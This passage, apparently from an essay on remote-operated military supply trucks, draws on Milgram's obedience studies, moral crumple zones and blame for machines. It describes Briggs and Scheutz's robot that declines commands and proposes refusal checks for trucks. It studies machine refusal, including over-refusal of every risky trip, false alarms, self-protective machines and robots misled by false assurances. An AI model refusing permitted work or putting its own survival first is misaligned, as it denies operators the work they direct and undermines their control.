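| Experimenter leaves, but can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 38% |
| Somebody else gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |

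In Milgram's experiments, people obeyed less when the victim was in the same room, but hearing him scream through a wall made almost no difference. A remote operator can see a man in the road without being near him, and none of Milgram's versions tested that situation. The experiments therefore don't show whether a good camera would make operators behave as if the man were near or far away.

The experimenter's distance had the opposite effect, since people obeyed less when he left. Remote driving changes both distances. A driver in a cab is close to the people on the road, while his commander may be only a voice on the radio. At a control station, he is far from those people, and the commander may be standing behind him. Both kinds of change raised obedience in Milgram's laboratory. An army could offset the second by putting operators in a different room from the officer who orders the trips,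 though the operators might then learn less about the plan.

The 93 percent figure fits dispatchers and loaders better than operators, because dispatchers and loaders do necessary work while somebody or something else does the harm. It also fits an operator who only approves the route that software proposes. Supply troops have always been in this position to some degree, because the driver who brings the shells does not fire them. Automation adds another step between their work and the harm.

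The two teachers who refused were also accomplices, and their example led more participants to refuse than the victim's screams did. The soldiers at Tallil refused together, whereas a single operator in charge of several trucks might have no colleague to refuse with. Several operators in one room could also push each other to continue, but in Milgram's experiments that effect was much weaker. When accomplices urged the participant to obey, 29 of 40 did, compared with 25 of 40 in the ordinary version.

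Each comparison rests on a few dozen people, so small differences mean little. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants. They found that eight factors affected obedience, including how close the victim was, how far away the experimenter was, whether other people refused and whether the participant gave the shocks personally. Across all 21 versions, most participants stopped before the end, and 43.6 percent continued to it.

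Historians have since found serious problems in Milgram's archive. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of classic social psychology, cites evidence that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance, then presented the result as a discovery. This casts more doubt on the headline compliance rate than on the differences between versions, since he could still have learned something by moving the victim, even with a tuned procedure. But Haslam and colleagues also mention "troubling discrepancies" between his published account and what his staff did. If the experimenter pressed harder in some versions than in others, the comparisons are unreliable too.

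Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation of his findings increasingly unconvincing. For predicting what operators will do, the explanation matters less than whether the pattern of behaviour he found is reliable.

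A newer experiment tested whether fear, supposedly the driver's strongest reason to refuse, makes people less willing to obey. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* repeated Milgram's procedure with two groups of 20, one of which expected to receive shocks for their own mistakes soon afterwards. The researchers thought this group would be less obedient, but nearly everyone in both groups kept pressing the buttons. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants may also not have thought that refusing would spare them, whereas the drivers at Tallil knew that staying behind would keep them off the road to Taji. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that frightened people disobey.

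All these participants were civilians who could leave without penalty, while soldiers train to obey and face punishment if they don't. Shocking a stranger is a fair comparison for following an order to drive through a crowd, but a poor one for following an order to take fuel across a muddy river bed. Milgram's work therefore gives some reason to worry about how remote operators would respond to unlawful orders, but very little reason to think they would object less to a bad plan.

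### Orders that pass through several people

An order to send a driverless truck may start at a headquarters, pass through a dispatcher and planning software, and end with an operator who clicks to approve the trip. Psychologists have studied shorter chains. *Only giving orders?* describes an optimistic possibility, in which the person who gives an order feels responsible for the result even if the person who carries it out does not. In the pessimistic one, neither feels responsible, because the commander did not perform the act and the subordinate did not choose it.

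Researchers test this without relying only on self-reports by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People who feel they caused the effect tend to judge the interval as shorter. *Only giving orders?* discusses an earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues that found no such shortening for either leaders or followers. That fits the pessimistic possibility, although failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

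*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* compared people who gave orders with people who only passed them on. The two groups' time estimates did not differ, but their feelings of responsibility did. The experiment had no group that performed the act directly, so the similar estimates could mean that both groups felt in control or that neither did.

These are small laboratory tasks, and none of them measured refusal. If the pessimistic possibility is right, though, an army could have a legally sound list of the people answerable for a trip, and none of them would feel responsible for stopping it. Asking one named person to decide whether the truck should go, and to give a reason, might help more than adding another approval step.

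### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, the opposite problem can arise, with one person getting more blame than he deserves. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. The public blames the nearest operator, who had little control over what the machine did, and this protects the machine's reputation.

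Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported "human error". But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the instrument the operators relied on was misleading. The pipe that set off the accident had been clogging for weeks while managers kept the reactor running.

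Air France Flight 447 is a harder case for her argument. In 2009 ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot handed over control, and the crew pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. The aircraft crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. The pilots did make a fatal mistake that was easy to correct. However, two of them had spent most of their careers watching automated systems fly, Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, and the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Elish adds that under the certification rules an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, which leaves only the pilot to blame if the handover then fails.

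The third case is closest to a supply truck. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Video showed the safety driver at the wheel looking down. Within days the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months later federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking, which might have stopped it in time, did not work while Uber's software was driving.

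Elish also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had already spent months finding the cause by the time the story became public. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians, and patients sued the manufacturer.

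She chose these cases to explain an idea, so they do not show how often it happens. They do suggest that it can be expected soon after a well-publicised accident in which somebody was visibly in a position to act. A driver monitoring a self-steering truck would be in that position, as was the lead crew in the earlier example of the tanker that killed a villager. The crew had a screen and a brake, and a newspaper would probably report that before anyone calculated that they could not have stopped in time. An army that wants to be fair to them should read the truck's log before naming a culprit.

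### Blaming the machine

Other research suggests that people may place some of the blame on the machine itself. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, cites earlier experiments in which people held AI systems responsible for harm, though less so than humans. According to Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues predict in a review of robot morality that people will hold robots more responsible as the robots become more autonomous.

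That seems to conflict with Elish, who expects a person to get the blame. Both could be right, but about different vehicles. Somebody at the wheel, as in Tempe, is the obvious person to blame, but when nobody is aboard and the operator is watching ten trucks, people may be more willing to blame the truck. If so, the operator's share of the blame would fall as automation increases.

Blaming a truck does little for the victim's family. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) describes how, after a harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. Like Sparrow, it holds that a machine cannot be one. Public anger might then move to the operator, or it might fade because the culprit is a machine, which would benefit an army more than it should.

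This research compares people with machines more than with other people, so it is less useful for predicting how blame would be divided among an operator, his commander and the manufacturer. In Elish's cases, managers and manufacturers at first received little blame when there was an operator to blame, but the manufacturer was blamed for the Therac-25. A commander who set the speed from a headquarters would probably be in a similar position to the plant managers at Three Mile Island, whose role became known later.

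Researchers can test such predictions by describing an invented accident to volunteers and changing only who was in control. But the volunteers learn all the relevant facts at once, whereas after a real accident the facts emerge over months. Elish thinks the operator is most exposed to blame in the first few days.

### A robot that declined an order

Software could make some refusals itself. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a robot that can turn down a spoken command and explain why. Before it accepts a command to do something, which they call X, it should be able to answer five questions:

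1. Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
2. Ability: is it physically able to do X?
3. Timing and priority: can it do X right now?
4. Role: does the speaker's position oblige it to do X?
5. Permissibility: would doing X violate a rule?

The program handles a command in stages. It works out whether the words are a request for action, then looks for a stored plan that would carry it out. If there is no plan, the robot says that it does not know how. Otherwise the program decides whether to adopt the request as a goal. In logical notation, where φ is the goal and α is the robot, the rule is:

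obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to pursue it and not permitted to leave it undone. Obligation depends on who is speaking. A supervisor can order most things, but only an administrator can order those on a reserved list. A single safety rule permits the robot to leave a goal undone whenever the action might harm anyone, including the robot.

In the demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The program accepts the goal and starts the action, but the action fails because the robot's sonar finds no support ahead, and the robot gives that reason. When the person repeats the command, the program has already recorded the missing support, so it rejects the goal before trying it, and the robot replies that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch the robot. The program treats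 the promise as an exception to the rule, and on the next command the robot walks off the edge.

Briggs and Scheutz present this as a proof of concept. They wrote the robot's explanations by hand for each type of case and had not yet tested the system with a wide range of commands. But they showed the robot declining to walk into an obstacle and rejecting a command from someone without the necessary authority.

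The promise to catch the robot should worry an army, because the program does not check whether the person can catch it or intends to. At Tallil the soldiers believed the fuel was contaminated, and a general later said it was good. A truck with this program would have set off for Taji once someone told it the fuel was good, whether or not that was true. Tests of software meant to decline illegal orders should therefore include false assurances.

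The safety rule would also need rewriting. Every supply trip in a war might harm somebody, so a truck that could decline any possibly harmful trip could decline them all. Engineers would have to replace "possibly" with an approved level of risk and decide how much the truck's own survival counts. In Ukraine, the seventh robot reached the trapped soldier because commanders were willing to lose it, and a machine built to protect itself might have stayed at the launch site.

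### Checks for a supply truck

A supply truck could answer a version of each of the five questions with equipment much simpler than a humanoid robot. The overrides in the table are suggestions, not existing rules.

| Question | What the truck could do | Who might override it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Stop if the road no longer matches its map | The operator, by taking over the steering |
| Ability | Report failing brakes or too little fuel for the return trip | A maintenance officer, for limited use |
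| Timing | Wait if the route is blocked | The operator, after looking through the cameras |
| Role | Reject commands from anyone without valid credentials | Nobody |
| Permissibility | Decline a load that another base has rejected, or a road it is not approved for | A named officer who did not order the trip |

False alarms could undermine these checks, as an example with contaminated fuel shows. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 loads are bad, and that a sensor catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the good ones. It would stop 59 loads, about 50 of them good. Commanders who found that six out of seven refusals were wrong would soon override them all by habit, including the nine correct ones. A second, independent test of the same quality would cut the false alarms to two or three and still catch eight of the ten bad loads. So the truck's refusal should trigger a second test, and overriding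 it should require that test's result rather than an officer's word.

A blocked route is easier to judge in one way, because the operator can see it. But ambushers would exploit the check for blocked routes first. Near the front, an operator will often have good reason to push on, and requiring a senior officer's permission could mean losing the load. The person watching the camera should therefore be able to override this check, unless people are blocking the road.

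Guide dog trainers call it "intelligent disobedience" when a dog ignores a command to cross the road because a car is coming. This works because the dog has noticed something its owner has not. A truck can likewise detect a worn brake or a mislabelled tank that people have missed, and it would be useful for it to refuse to drive. But it would have only the information people had given it about whether an outpost needs the fuel badly enough to justify the risk, or whether the unit waiting for the fuel is burning villages.

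A truck's refusal might still help an operator who wants to object. Milgram's participants found it much easier to stop when somebody else had stopped first, and an operator who can point to a warning on the screen does not have to object alone. But the operator might also become less careful and assume that a trip is sound because no warning has appeared. An army could find out which happens by giving operators flawed plans in a simulator, with the warnings switched on for half of the operators.
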